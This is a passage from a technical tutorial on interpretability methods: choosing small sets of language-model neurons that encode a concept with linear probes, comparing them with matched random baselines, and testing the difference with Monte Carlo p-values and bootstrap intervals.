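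Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, reduces this problem by cutting the set gradually. It works as follows:

1. Train an elastic-net probe on the whole pool.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest coefficients, for example half of them.
3. Train a new probe on these and repeat, with smaller cuts as the set shrinks.

If we remove one neuron at a time in the example, one of the copies goes first. The other copy then gets the full coefficient of 1.0 and stays to the end. Halving from 1,024 neurons to 8 and then removing one at a time until a single neuron is left takes 15 fits, and it gives a set of every size from 8 to 1. The procedure is a form of backward elimination that needs less computation because it uses coefficients instead of measuring the effect of removing each neuron. It can still discard both copies if a large cut removes them in the same step.

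Some recent work replaces the linear probe with decision trees. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses XGBoost to train 100 small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and keeps every neuron that any tree uses. Each tree makes at most seven yes-or-no splits on activations, so the method can select up to 700 neurons per layer. Trees can use a neuron whose activation is, for example, 0 or 2 for French and 1 for English, which a logistic probe cannot. If the claim is about linear probes, however, neurons that are useful only to trees take up places in the set without raising the probe's score.

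### Choosing a method

The table below gives the number of probes, including the final one, that each method trains for *d* neurons and a budget of *k*. It also gives the numbers for a budget of five.

| Method | Probes trained | *d* = 1,024 | *d* = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by mean difference, F-statistic, mutual information or average precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking by one-neuron probes | *d* + 1 | 1,025 | 16,385 |
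| Forward selection | *kd* − *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | 5,110 | 81,910 |
| Backward elimination | [*d*(*d* + 1) − *k*(*k* + 1)]/2 | 524,785 | 134 million |
| Matching pursuit | *k* | 5 | 5 |
| L1 at one penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive thresholding, halving to 8 | one per step | 11 | 15 |
| Gaussian probe with greedy search | 1, then as many evaluations as forward selection | 1 | 1 |

The probes take different amounts of compute to train. Forward selection trains probes on at most five neurons, while L1, backward elimination and adaptive thresholding start with probes on the entire pool.

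For a quick scan of many concepts and layers, Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference. The F-statistic seems a better default, since it takes the same amount of compute and isn't affected by the scale of a neuron's activations. Average precision is a reasonable choice if the concept is rare and the researcher is looking for single neurons. A scan can show which layers are worth searching, but the top five neurons may be near-duplicates of one another.

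To plot the score against *k*, the researcher needs good sets of many sizes. Adaptive thresholding is the cheapest way to get them over a wide range, and it is what Gurnee and colleagues recommend. For budgets up to about ten, forward selection is affordable and measures each neuron's contribution directly. L1 rankings can also cover a range, but their advantage may depend on the budget: *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which tested correlated concepts, found L1 better for the smallest sets and the mean difference generally ahead somewhere between 5 and 10 neurons. ("What comparisons with random sets and with exhaustive search have found" compares the scores.)

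A heuristic alone cannot prove that a set of neurons is the smallest possible. If forward selection finds four neurons that reach the threshold τ, the minimum is at most four, but proving that it is exactly four requires ruling out every set of three. The work grows quickly with the size claimed. Showing that a concept needs at least two neurons takes one probe per neuron, or 16 seconds for a layer of 16,384. Showing that it needs at least three means testing every pair, which takes 37 hours for the layer or nine minutes for a pool of 1,024. Larger claims require an exact solver. Unless every set of three has been ruled out, the accurate claim is "at most four neurons". Removing each of the four in turn takes only four more probes and shows whether the set is irreducible, which is a weaker property than being the smallest but is worth reporting.

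A researcher can combine these methods in the two-stage search that Gurnee and colleagues suggest. For a model with 32 layers, the first stage could rank every neuron by its F-statistic and keep the top 1,024 in each layer. At a millisecond per probe, forward selection of five neurons then takes about five seconds per layer, or less than three minutes for the whole model. In the few best layers, the researcher can reduce the pool to about 50 neurons and run an exact search.

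The filter needs the most care because an exact search can't recover a neuron that the filter has removed. If a ranking keeps A and B but drops C, the search will only show that A and B are the best pair in the pool, even if C belongs to a better one. A pool of 50 is safer if it combines neurons from several methods, such as the top 20 by F-statistic, the first 20 from forward selection and those with the largest L1 coefficients.

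It also helps to train a probe on the few best neurons and then add the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with its errors, as matching pursuit does. This requires one more fit and can find a neuron that has no mean difference but cancels the noise in a good one. It will usually miss pairs in which both neurons are weak alone. Finding those requires testing pairs directly, which takes nine minutes for a pool of 1,024 neurons and is often worth the time.

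## Building the random sets to compare with

A heuristic returns a set of neurons and a score. To judge the score, the researcher needs to know what sets chosen with no knowledge of the concept would get. The basic procedure is short:

1. Draw many random sets of *k* neurons, where *k* is the size of the chosen set.
2. Train a new probe on each one, with the same training data, type of probe, scaling and tuning as for the chosen set.
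3. Score all the probes on the same held-out data.

Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Worse than Random*, use this baseline to test methods that select columns of a dataset without looking at labels. They draw *R* = 100 sets $S_1, \dots, S_R$ and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} v(S_r), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(v(S_r)-\mu\big)^2}$$

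The chosen set and the random sets have to be tested with the same kind of probe, because a better probe can make up for worse neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) trained a linear probe and the Gaussian probe described earlier on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with random or deliberately bad neurons than the other did with its top-ranked neurons, for at least some set sizes.

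Differences in scale between neurons can also bias the comparison. *NeuroActiSep* uses linear probes with a squared penalty but doesn't put their inputs on a common scale, so the penalty disadvantages neurons with small values, as an L1 penalty also would. The method selects neurons by the raw size of a mean difference, so its random sets probably contain more neurons with small values than its chosen sets do. Standardising every neuron would remove this possible advantage for the chosen sets.

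The right pool to draw random sets from depends on the claim being tested. Gurnee and colleagues drew theirs from the filtered pools of 1,024 neurons, so every "random" neuron in Pythia 6.9B was already in the top sixteenth of its layer by mean difference. This baseline measures what the last selection step adds to the filter, so measuring what the whole search adds requires random sets drawn from the unfiltered layer.

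### Why one random set is not a baseline

Suppose one neuron in 20 is informative about a concept. A set of five with at least one informative neuron scores 0.80, and a set with none scores 0.40. The chance that a random set contains an informative neuron is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

A heuristic that scores 0.60 will beat a single random set by 0.20 about three times in four and lose by 0.20 otherwise, so either result is mostly luck. Averaging the scores of 100 random sets will give the true mean of 0.49, give or take 0.02.

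But the mean isn't enough either. The heuristic's 0.60 is above it, yet almost a quarter of random sets score 0.80. The standard deviation is 0.17, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean starts at 0.32, which is lower than any set scores. It is therefore better to show percentiles, as Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, do with a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their random sets, or simply to plot every draw. ("Confidence intervals and tests for the comparison" covers how many draws to make and how to test the difference.)

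A single random draw is least reliable for small sets, because one informative neuron picked by chance can determine the score. Small sets also matter most for claims that a handful of neurons encode a concept.

### Which neurons to draw

The simplest baseline draws neurons uniformly at random, but a chosen set can beat it for uninteresting reasons. Other baselines match the random sets to the chosen set on some property, so that property can't explain why the chosen set does better.

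| Comparison sets | Explanation that a clear win rules out |
|---|---|
| Uniform draws from all layers | Any neurons in the model would do |
| Same number of neurons from each layer | The chosen neurons are merely in good layers |
| Same variance or firing rate | They are merely more active than most |
| Neurons correlated with the chosen ones | Similar neurons would do just as well |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | The ranking is unrelated to the concept |
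| First *k* neurons of a random ordering | The score would rise as fast in any order |

**Layers.** Suppose a heuristic chooses five neurons from layer 20 of a model with 32 equally large layers. About 85% of five-neuron sets drawn uniformly from the whole model contain none from that layer. If layer 20 is where the model represents the concept, the chosen set may easily outperform the random sets even if its neurons are ordinary for the layer. Layer-matched random sets, which have exactly as many neurons from each layer as the chosen set, remove this advantage. *NeuroActiSep* draws 250 of them for each of seven budgets from 4 to 256 neurons.

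Vankadaru and colleagues find the layer where a probe on all the neurons works best, then take both the chosen set and the random sets from that layer. This is a fair test of the neurons, but it can't show that the layer is special. To make a claim about where the concept is encoded, the researcher also needs random sets from other layers.

A neuron's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it is active. If 40% of a layer's neurons never fire on the dataset, a random set of five has on average only three that do, so a heuristic could beat random sets just by avoiding the silent neurons. To prevent this, each random set can be built by replacing each chosen neuron with a random one that is about as active.

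*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows the trade-off in this kind of matching, using units of sparse autoencoders. It pairs units from one quarter of a ranking with units of similar firing frequency from the other three quarters, and drops a unit if no unused partner is close enough. The limit is a difference in percentile rank:

| Largest difference allowed | Units that found a partner | Remaining difference in firing frequency, in standard deviations |
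|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.72 |
| 20 percentile points | 86% | 0.17 |
| 10 percentile points | 70% | 0.08 |
| 5 percentile points | 55% | 0.03 |

A random baseline can reuse neurons from one draw to the next, so suitable matches are less scarce. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, about 1,600 are within five percentile points of a typical neuron. Neurons at the extremes are harder to match, since the most active neuron in a layer may fire far more strongly than one at the 96th percentile. It's better to match these neurons on the actual value than on the rank.

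Matching on total variance is also a problem because the concept itself contributes to that variance. Neuron H from the previous section has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each language, and its means for the two languages differ by 0.6. If the languages are equally common, its total variance is 0.2² + 0.6²/4 = 0.13, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between languages. Matching on the total would favour other neurons that detect French, or neurons that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. It is safer to match on the variance within each class.

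The choice of which property to match also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies a coordinate with extremely large values in small language models. When the researchers disturbed this coordinate, the network pulled it back more strongly than it did a random coordinate with the same norm. This seemed to be a mechanism specific to that coordinate, but controls matched for activation size showed that size accounted for the effect.

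**Correlated neurons.** The researcher can also replace each chosen neuron with a random one from, say, the 20 whose activations correlate with it most. If these sets score nearly as well, the chosen neurons belong to a larger group whose members work about equally well. In the earlier example with three neurons, A and C reach 81.6%, and replacing A with its near-copy B gives 80.5%. With only a uniform baseline, A could look special even though B is almost as good.

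The type of correlation affects what this baseline tests. Two neurons as selective as H have a correlation of 0.69 over a balanced dataset even if their noise is independent, because both respond to French. Correlation over the whole dataset therefore finds other detectors of the concept as well as copies. Correlation within each language finds neurons that share noise with the chosen ones but may not respond to French at all. Correlation over the whole dataset is better for testing whether other neurons could replace the chosen ones.

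**Lowest-ranked neurons.** Antverg and Belinkov reverse each ranking and train probes on the neurons that had ranked lowest. This is a weak test because even a poor ranking may put silent neurons at the bottom. *NeuroActiSep* therefore adds a second control, drawn from neurons in the upper half by variation but the lower half by score. If the top-ranked neurons beat both controls, this shows that the score contains information about the concept, but not that those neurons are better than average ones.

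A control set drawn from the lowest-ranked neurons can fail if the score can be negative. When a researcher ranks neurons by mean difference without taking the absolute value, the lowest-ranked neurons are those whose activation drops most when the concept is present. A probe can use them just as well as the top-ranked neurons by giving them negative coefficients.

**Random orderings.** To compare whole curves of score against *k*, Rajabinasab and colleagues give every feature a random number between 0 and 1 and sort the features by it. The first *k* features are then a uniform random set for any *k*, and each set contains all the smaller ones, as in a ranking. The curve also shows how many random neurons it takes to match a chosen set. If four chosen neurons score 0.90 and random orderings need 200 to reach the same score, comparing 4 with 200 shows the advantage more vividly than a difference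 in F1 does.

Scores along one ordering are not independent, because an ordering that happens to start with a French neuron will score well at every set size. The researcher therefore needs many orderings. Testing 100 orderings at the nine set sizes of the earlier example curve takes 900 probes.

### Random directions

A researcher can mix all the neurons in a layer at random instead of drawing random neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used two such controls, which test different things.

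The first is the random-matrix test mentioned earlier. A *d* × *d* matrix of Gaussian numbers is almost certainly invertible, so the new coordinates contain the same information as the *d* neurons, and a probe on all of them could make the same predictions. The researchers took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean difference, trained a probe on each one and kept the 50 best by F1 on new data. They did the same with the original neurons, and averaged the new coordinates' results over five random matrices. Since the search was the same, the neurons' better scores are evidence that the original coordinates are special. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the difference, because their phrase dataset is easy and other features of the context probably help the random directions.

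The second control projects the layer onto *k* random directions and trains a probe on the results, with no search at all. Each direction includes a little of every neuron. Suppose the noise in the neurons is independent with equal variance, and *D* is the separation between the classes for the whole layer, as in the earlier accuracy formula. For *k* random directions at right angles to each other, the average squared separation is

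$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_k^2\big] = \frac{k}{d}\, D^2$$

On average, *k* random neurons capture the same share of the signal as *k* random directions, but the spread is very different. If a single neuron holds all the signal, a random set of neurons usually misses it and occasionally captures all of it, while random directions nearly always capture a small share. With *D* = 4 and 16,384 neurons, five random directions give an accuracy of about 51% and 500 give about 64%. Real activations are correlated, so fewer directions may be enough. Vankadaru and colleagues report that low-dimensional random projections keep most of the signal they study.

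A chosen set that beats *k* random directions has an advantage over an equally small summary of the layer. But only the first control, which repeats the search in mixed coordinates, can show that this advantage comes from using neurons rather than from the search.

### Shuffled and arbitrary labels

To measure how much a search gains by luck, a researcher can also keep the same neurons, shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the entire search, including any filtering. In the earlier example with 10,000 useless neurons and 100 passages, the best accuracy would be about 69% on the data used for the search. Reaching 70% on that data with the real labels would therefore be almost no evidence that the neurons encode the concept. On held-out data, shuffled labels should give chance performance on average. If they don't, information is probably leaking from the test set into the search.

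Shuffling individual examples destroys every regularity, including ones the probe could exploit without any knowledge of the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep one such regularity. Their test concept is the part of speech, with 45 possible tags. In the control task, each word gets a random tag, and every occurrence of the word has the same one. A probe can then succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

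$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it was nearly as accurate on the random tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy.

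Two objections limit what selectivity can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a rather trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe. Replacing the trained model with a random one lowered this accuracy substantially, so it must also depend on how easily words can be recognised from the activations.

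Memorisation by the probe is a minor concern for very small sets. Five neurons that are each on or off have only 32 combinations, far too few to store tags for thousands of words. The search is more flexible, because it can choose among 10¹⁹ sets. A control task should therefore include a new search for neurons using the control labels, instead of reusing the set found for the real concept.

### An untrained network

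The researcher can also repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, extending the earlier check on the choice of negative examples. If the trained network does clearly better, the input text and architecture alone can't explain the result. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this control when counting neurons that have close counterparts in other models, to check that bigger networks don't get more matches just because they have more candidates. It also shuffles the input positions for one model in each pair. This preserves how often and how strongly each neuron fires but breaks the link to the text, and the number of matches falls to between about 20 and 100.

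A trained network that fails to beat an untrained one may still have learned the concept. Hewitt and Liang ran a linear probe on ELMo's word embeddings after passing them through an untrained network. It was 96.3% accurate on parts of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. On the control task it was 75.7% accurate, against 65.2% for ELMo. The probe on the untrained network apparently reached its similar part-of-speech score by relying more on recognising words, which was harder to do from ELMo's second layer.

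Better results than an untrained network are also hard to attribute to what the trained network represents, because training changes other properties too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares trained image networks with random ones that share some property with them. In AlexNet, matching the random network's activation sparsity (its share of inactive units) to the trained network's removed 87% of the gap between the two. For a claim about neurons, it would be sensible to check at least that the untrained neurons are active about as often as the trained ones.

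### Giving random search the same effort

The average random set is a weak baseline for a heuristic that tries thousands of sets. Forward selection of five neurons from a pool of 1,024 trains 5,110 probes and keeps the best at each step. The best of 5,110 random sets would also beat the average.

An equal-effort baseline accounts for this. The researcher draws as many random sets as the heuristic examined, trains a probe on each, and picks the best set using the same selection data as the heuristic. The researcher then compares only that set with the heuristic's set on the test data. Picking the best random set by its test score would give the random sets an unfair advantage.

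Such a baseline can be surprisingly strong. The chance that the best of *N* random sets is among the top fraction *q* of all sets is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

For *q* = 5%, this reaches 95% at *N* = 59. The result doesn't depend on the size of the layer, the size of the sets or the distribution of their scores.

| Random sets examined | With 95% probability, the best is in the top |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
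| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 5,110 (as many as forward selection from 1,024) | 0.06% |
| 81,910 (as many as forward selection from 16,384) | 0.004% |

In the example where 23% of random sets score 0.80, the best of 59 random sets will almost certainly score 0.80. A heuristic that examined 59 sets and returned one scoring 0.60 would have beaten the random average of 0.49 but done worse than picking the best of 59 random sets. The percentages in the table are based on scores on the selection data. On new data, the best random set will usually score lower, because part of its lead was luck, but so will the heuristic's set.

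Rajabinasab and colleagues point out that, in neighbouring fields, random search has found settings for learning algorithms as good as those from grid search with a fraction of the computation, and has often matched sophisticated searches for network architectures. *Stochastic Sequential Search in Very-High-Dimensional Feature Selection* (2026) compares two kinds of heuristic, a step-by-step search and several rankings, with the same number of evaluations. It also examines how many evaluations the search needs before it overtakes the rankings.

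A selection method's effort can be hard to measure. A ranking by mean difference trains only one probe, but it scores every neuron in the layer. Matching the number of probes would allow only one random set, which is too few for a baseline. Since random sets take little computation, the researcher can instead draw one for each neuron scored.

The count should also include the researcher's own choices. If they tried four heuristics in each of 32 layers and kept the best result, they ran 128 searches. The random baseline should then also be the best result from any of the 32 layers, using as many random sets as all 128 searches examined.

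### How little a win can show

Suppose a concept depends on exactly five special neurons in a layer of 16,384. The probability that a random set of five contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{16{,}379}{5} \Big/ \binom{16{,}384}{5} \approx \frac{5 \times 5}{16{,}384} \approx 0.15\%.$$

Suppose a set scores 0.35 with none of the special neurons, 0.50 with one and 0.95 with all five. A heuristic that finds only one of the five scores far below the best set, but it still beats 99.8% of random sets, which most readers would take as strong support.

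Drawing more random sets hardly helps. Among 1,000 random sets, one or two should contain a special neuron, and the chance that any set contains two is less than 0.1%. Even with 81,910 sets, the number that forward selection examines in the whole layer, that chance is only 6%. So if a random search tries as many sets as forward selection, its best set will almost certainly contain only one or two special neurons.

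The situation changes when informative neurons are common or the sets are large. The table gives the probability that a random set contains at least one informative neuron:

| Informative neurons in the layer | Sets of 5 | Sets of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 9% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 500 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 84% | over 99.9% |

Comparing a chosen set of neurons with random sets is more informative when the chosen set loses than when it wins. If many random sets of five do as well as the chosen one, the information must be widespread, which undermines the claim that these particular neurons are special. If the chosen set wins, informative neurons are probably rare. Random sets are then least likely to come near the best set, so the comparison can't distinguish an excellent heuristic for choosing neurons from a mediocre one.

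To measure how close a heuristic gets to the best set, the researcher needs a case where the best set is known. In a small pool of neurons, an exhaustive search can find it. In a full layer, the researcher can create a known best set by adding five artificial neurons as columns in the table of activations. Each column on its own should reveal little about the concept, but their noise should cancel when they are combined, so that together they separate the classes almost perfectly. If the heuristic fails to find these five neurons, it could also miss a real group of the same kind, no matter how many random sets it beats.

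## Confidence intervals and tests for the comparison

Once a researcher has scored the random sets, they can estimate how likely a random set is to score at least as well as the chosen set. For example, a chosen set of eight neurons has an AUROC of 0.75 on the test data. The researcher draws 250 random sets of eight neurons from the same layers, and their AUROCs have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Two of the 250 score 0.75 or higher.

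### What "plus or minus" measures

If someone repeated the study, the numbers could change for four reasons:

| What changes | Effect on the running example |
|---|---|
| The random sets drawn | A different list of 250 scores, with almost the same mean |
| The test examples | All 251 scores change, mostly in the same direction |
| The training data | The heuristic may choose other neurons, and every probe gets new coefficients |
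| The seed | Different data splits and random choices in training |

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which tests neurons in medical language models, lists several sources of randomness in its results, including the random groups of neurons, the random controls for its interventions, and trials that depend on the seed.

Seeds matter most if they change the units themselves. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same language models. In five of the ten models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important units had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random units. The neurons of a fixed network don't have this problem, but a claim about networks in general would require retraining the network.

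A "plus or minus" usually covers only one of these sources, and a single paper can use several kinds. *NeuroActiSep* reports these standard deviations for linear probes on one model, Mistral 7B, using three sets of factual questions:

| Score | What varies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons, CounterFact | Three folds, with neurons reselected in each | 0.006 |
| Random sets, CounterFact | 50 random sets | 0.002 |
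| Chosen neurons, TriviaQA | 10,000 resamples of the test questions | 0.004 |
| Chosen neurons, TruthfulQA | Five folds | 0.033 |

The eightfold difference between the last two figures comes mostly from the size of the test sets. A TruthfulQA fold has about 157 questions, and the TriviaQA test set has about 9,600. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the smaller size alone would raise 0.004 to about 0.031. The 0.033 is also for a single fold. The average of five folds is more precise, though by less than the usual factor of √5, because the folds share training data.

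How the test examples affect the error bound also depends on the score. For recall, the bound from Yan and colleagues depends only on the number of positive examples. With 50 positives, it is 0.19 at the 95% level.

### Two intervals around the random mean

A 95% confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the 250 draws determine the average score of all possible random sets:

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.70 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{250}} = 0.6975 \text{ to } 0.7025$$

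The middle 95% of the random sets themselves covers a much wider range. If their scores are roughly bell-shaped, it is

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma = 0.70 \pm 1.96 \times 0.02 \approx 0.66 \text{ to } 0.74.$$

The chosen set's score of 0.75 is outside both intervals, but only the second, which covers the middle 95% of random sets, shows that the score is unusual. A set that scored 0.71 would be well outside the confidence interval for the mean, even though 31% of random sets do at least as well. About 90% of the random sets are outside that interval, and it shrinks as more sets are drawn. With 25,000 random sets, it would run from 0.69975 to 0.70025, and almost any set of neurons would be outside it. The middle 95% would stay about as wide, because drawing more sets doesn't make their scores more alike.

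Scores of small sets are often not bell-shaped, so it is safer to read the range from the sorted list. With 250 sets, this means dropping the six lowest and six highest scores. The ends of the range are uncertain because so few sets lie beyond them, and their standard error is about 0.003 in the running example.

Vankadaru and colleagues report the two kinds of variation separately. Besides the percentile band for their random sets, they give confidence intervals for AUROC, which show how much a score depends on the roughly 21,000 examples. These intervals are only about 0.01 wide, but they don't show how a set ranks among random ones.

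### The Monte Carlo p-value

A p-value puts a number on how unusual the chosen set is. If *b* of the *N* random sets score at least as high as the chosen set, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

With two of 250 this is 3/251, or 0.012. The smallest possible value, when no random set does as well, is 1/251, or 0.004.

The added one comes from counting the chosen set itself. If it were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 251 places in the ranking, and its chance of coming third or better would be 3/251. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using *b*/*N* instead makes the test too lenient. A researcher who uses 20 draws and accepts any set with *b*/*N* of at most 0.05 would accept 2 in 21 random sets, or 9.5%.

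The error is small for a single test with many draws, but it can be serious with many tests. If a researcher compares each of 16,384 neurons with 1,000 random draws and none is special, about 16 will still beat every draw. Their *b*/*N* is zero, so they remain significant after any correction for the number of tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact.

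The formula assumes that a chosen set with nothing special about it would be interchangeable with the random ones. Phipson and Smyth write about genetics, where researchers can permute either the genes or the samples. They recommend permuting samples, because permuting genes treats the genes as independent, which they usually aren't. Drawing random sets of neurons is like permuting genes, while shuffling labels is like permuting samples. A heuristic might favour correlated or very active neurons for reasons unrelated to the concept, which would make its sets not interchangeable with uniform draws. Matching the random sets to the chosen one ("Building the random sets to compare with") reduces this problem.

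Repeating the search with shuffled labels avoids this problem, and the same formula gives the p-value. However, this tests only whether the neurons carry any information about the concept. In the running example, random sets already average 0.70, so almost any set would beat the 0.5 obtained with shuffled labels.

### How many random sets to draw

A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 draws, and 0.01 requires at least 99. As Phipson and Smyth point out, using few draws makes the test less powerful but not invalid.

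Using few draws also makes the p-value less repeatable. If 0.8% of all random sets reach 0.75, a sample of 250 will usually include zero to four of them, which gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.020. With 2,500 draws, the p-value would usually be between 0.005 and 0.012. At the earlier rate of a millisecond each, 2,500 small probes take a few seconds to train, so there is little reason to stop at 250.

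Testing each random set takes more compute when it requires running the whole model. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the same concept in sound and in text. They shifted the activations of these neurons and counted how often the model gave the target answer, then did the same with five random sets for each concept. With five random sets, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

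They therefore used a t-test that asks whether the chosen set could be one more draw from the same distribution:

$$t = \frac{v(S) - \mu}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/N}}$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of a single draw, and the 1/*N* accounts for the uncertainty in the mean. The researcher compares *t* with a t-distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom. If five random sets had the mean and standard deviation of the running example, *t* would be 2.28 and the one-sided p-value would be 0.042.

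The test can reach such a low value only by assuming that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, which five draws can't confirm. In the earlier example, where 23% of random sets score 0.80 and the rest score 0.40, all five draws score 0.40 about 28% of the time. Their standard deviation is then zero, so a chosen set that scores 0.80 looks infinitely significant even though 23% of random sets score the same.

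Lin and colleagues also used a rank test, which doesn't need this assumption. For each concept, they ranked the chosen set among the six sets tested. If it were just another random set, its expected rank would be 3.5, and its average rank over 24 concepts would usually fall within 0.7 of that. The actual averages were 1.17, 1.21 and 2.50 in three models. Combining concepts this way can give strong evidence that the chosen sets tend to be better, even with few draws per concept, but it doesn't show which ones are.

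### Bootstrapping the difference

The Monte Carlo p-value treats the test examples as fixed. To see how much the lead of 0.05 depends on them, a researcher can use a paired bootstrap for the difference

$$\Delta = v(S) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} v(S_r).$$

The steps are:

1. Save the score that each of the 251 probes gives to every test example.
2. Draw examples from the test set with replacement until there are as many as before. Some examples will appear several times and others not at all.
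3. Compute all 251 AUROCs on this resample, and subtract the average for the random sets from the AUROC of the chosen set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval for Δ.

The procedure is fast because it trains no new probes. It scores every probe on the same resample, which makes the comparison paired. An example that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the others, so much of the variation cancels when we subtract their scores.

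Suppose the chosen set's AUROC and the random average each have a standard error of 0.015, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.0095, and the interval for Δ is 0.031 to 0.069. Resampling the examples separately for the chosen set and the random sets would widen the interval to 0.008 to 0.092.

Comparing two separate intervals can be misleading for the same reason. In this example, the intervals for the chosen set (0.721 to 0.779) and the random average (0.671 to 0.729) overlap, yet the interval for the difference is clearly above zero. Vankadaru and colleagues compare the effects of intervening on selected neurons (0.012) and random neurons (0.008), and report an interval for the difference of −0.0002 to 0.0096. That interval is about a quarter narrower than it would be if the errors were independent.

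The interval for Δ and the p-value measure different things. With enough test examples, a lead of 0.005 would have an interval above zero even though 40% of random sets in the running example have a larger lead over the mean. A researcher needs both the interval, to show that the lead would persist on new examples, and the distribution over random sets, to show that few other sets have a lead as large.

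If there are only a few random sets, step 2 should also resample the sets. With 250 sets this barely matters, because their average has a standard error of 0.0013. With five sets the standard error is 0.009, about as large as the error from the test examples.

For a rare concept, it is also sensible to resample the positive and negative examples separately, as *NeuroActiSep* does, so that each resample has the same number of positives. This doesn't make up for having too few positives. With ten, every resample draws from the same ten, so the interval can't reflect the kinds of positive example that are missing.

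### Examples that share a source

The ordinary bootstrap treats examples as independent, which they often aren't. Seven answers to one question, or twenty passages from one article, tend to be easy or hard together. The remedy is to resample whole groups in step 2. If the test set has 100 questions with seven answers each, the researcher draws 100 questions with replacement and includes all seven answers each time a question is drawn.

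A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* examples come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two examples in the same group, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. With 700 answers in groups of seven and a correlation of 0.5, this is 175. The ordinary bootstrap would therefore give an interval only half as wide as it should be.

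The right group is the largest unit that could make examples succeed or fail together. *NeuroActiSep* keeps all the paraphrases of a fact in the same fold, along with their paired examples. Delisle and Tan checked one of their results by resampling training seeds and evaluation articles together, and it didn't change. But a bootstrap over only a handful of groups is unreliable, so it may be better to report the result for each group.

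### Repeating the selection

The bootstrap above keeps the neurons and the probes fixed, which suits a claim about these eight neurons as long as the test data weren't used to choose them. For a claim about the heuristic, such as "this method finds better neurons than chance", the interval must also account for variation in the training data.

Keeping the neurons fixed is a serious mistake if the researcher chose them using the same examples that are being resampled. In an earlier example, the best of 10,000 useless neurons classified 69 of 100 passages correctly by luck. If we resample those 100 passages and keep that neuron, the accuracy averages 69% again, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. The interval excludes the neuron's true accuracy of 50% because every resample is drawn from the same passages on which the neuron happened to do well.

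A researcher can avoid this by repeating the whole search inside each resample:

1. Resample the training data, by group if necessary.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including the filter, the selection of neurons and the choice of settings.
3. Draw new random sets that match the newly chosen set, and train all the probes on the resampled data.
4. Resample the separate test data and compute the difference Δ.

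If there is no separate test set, the researcher can score each resample's probes on the examples left out of that resample, about 37% of the data. In the example with useless neurons, these scores would average about 50%. Copies of one example must not appear in both the training and validation parts of a resample, since that would leak information ("Preparing the data, the pool of neurons and the stopping rule").

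The earlier forward selection takes about five seconds per layer, so running it on 1,000 resamples takes about 85 minutes per layer. An exact search limited to one minute per resample would take up to 17 hours. Reselecting the neurons in each fold of a cross-validation, as *NeuroActiSep* does, is faster, but three folds give only a rough estimate of the variation. The resampled searches also show how often each neuron is chosen (discussed in "Checking whether the set is stable and the only one"). They slightly underestimate the score, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

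### Many budgets, layers and concepts

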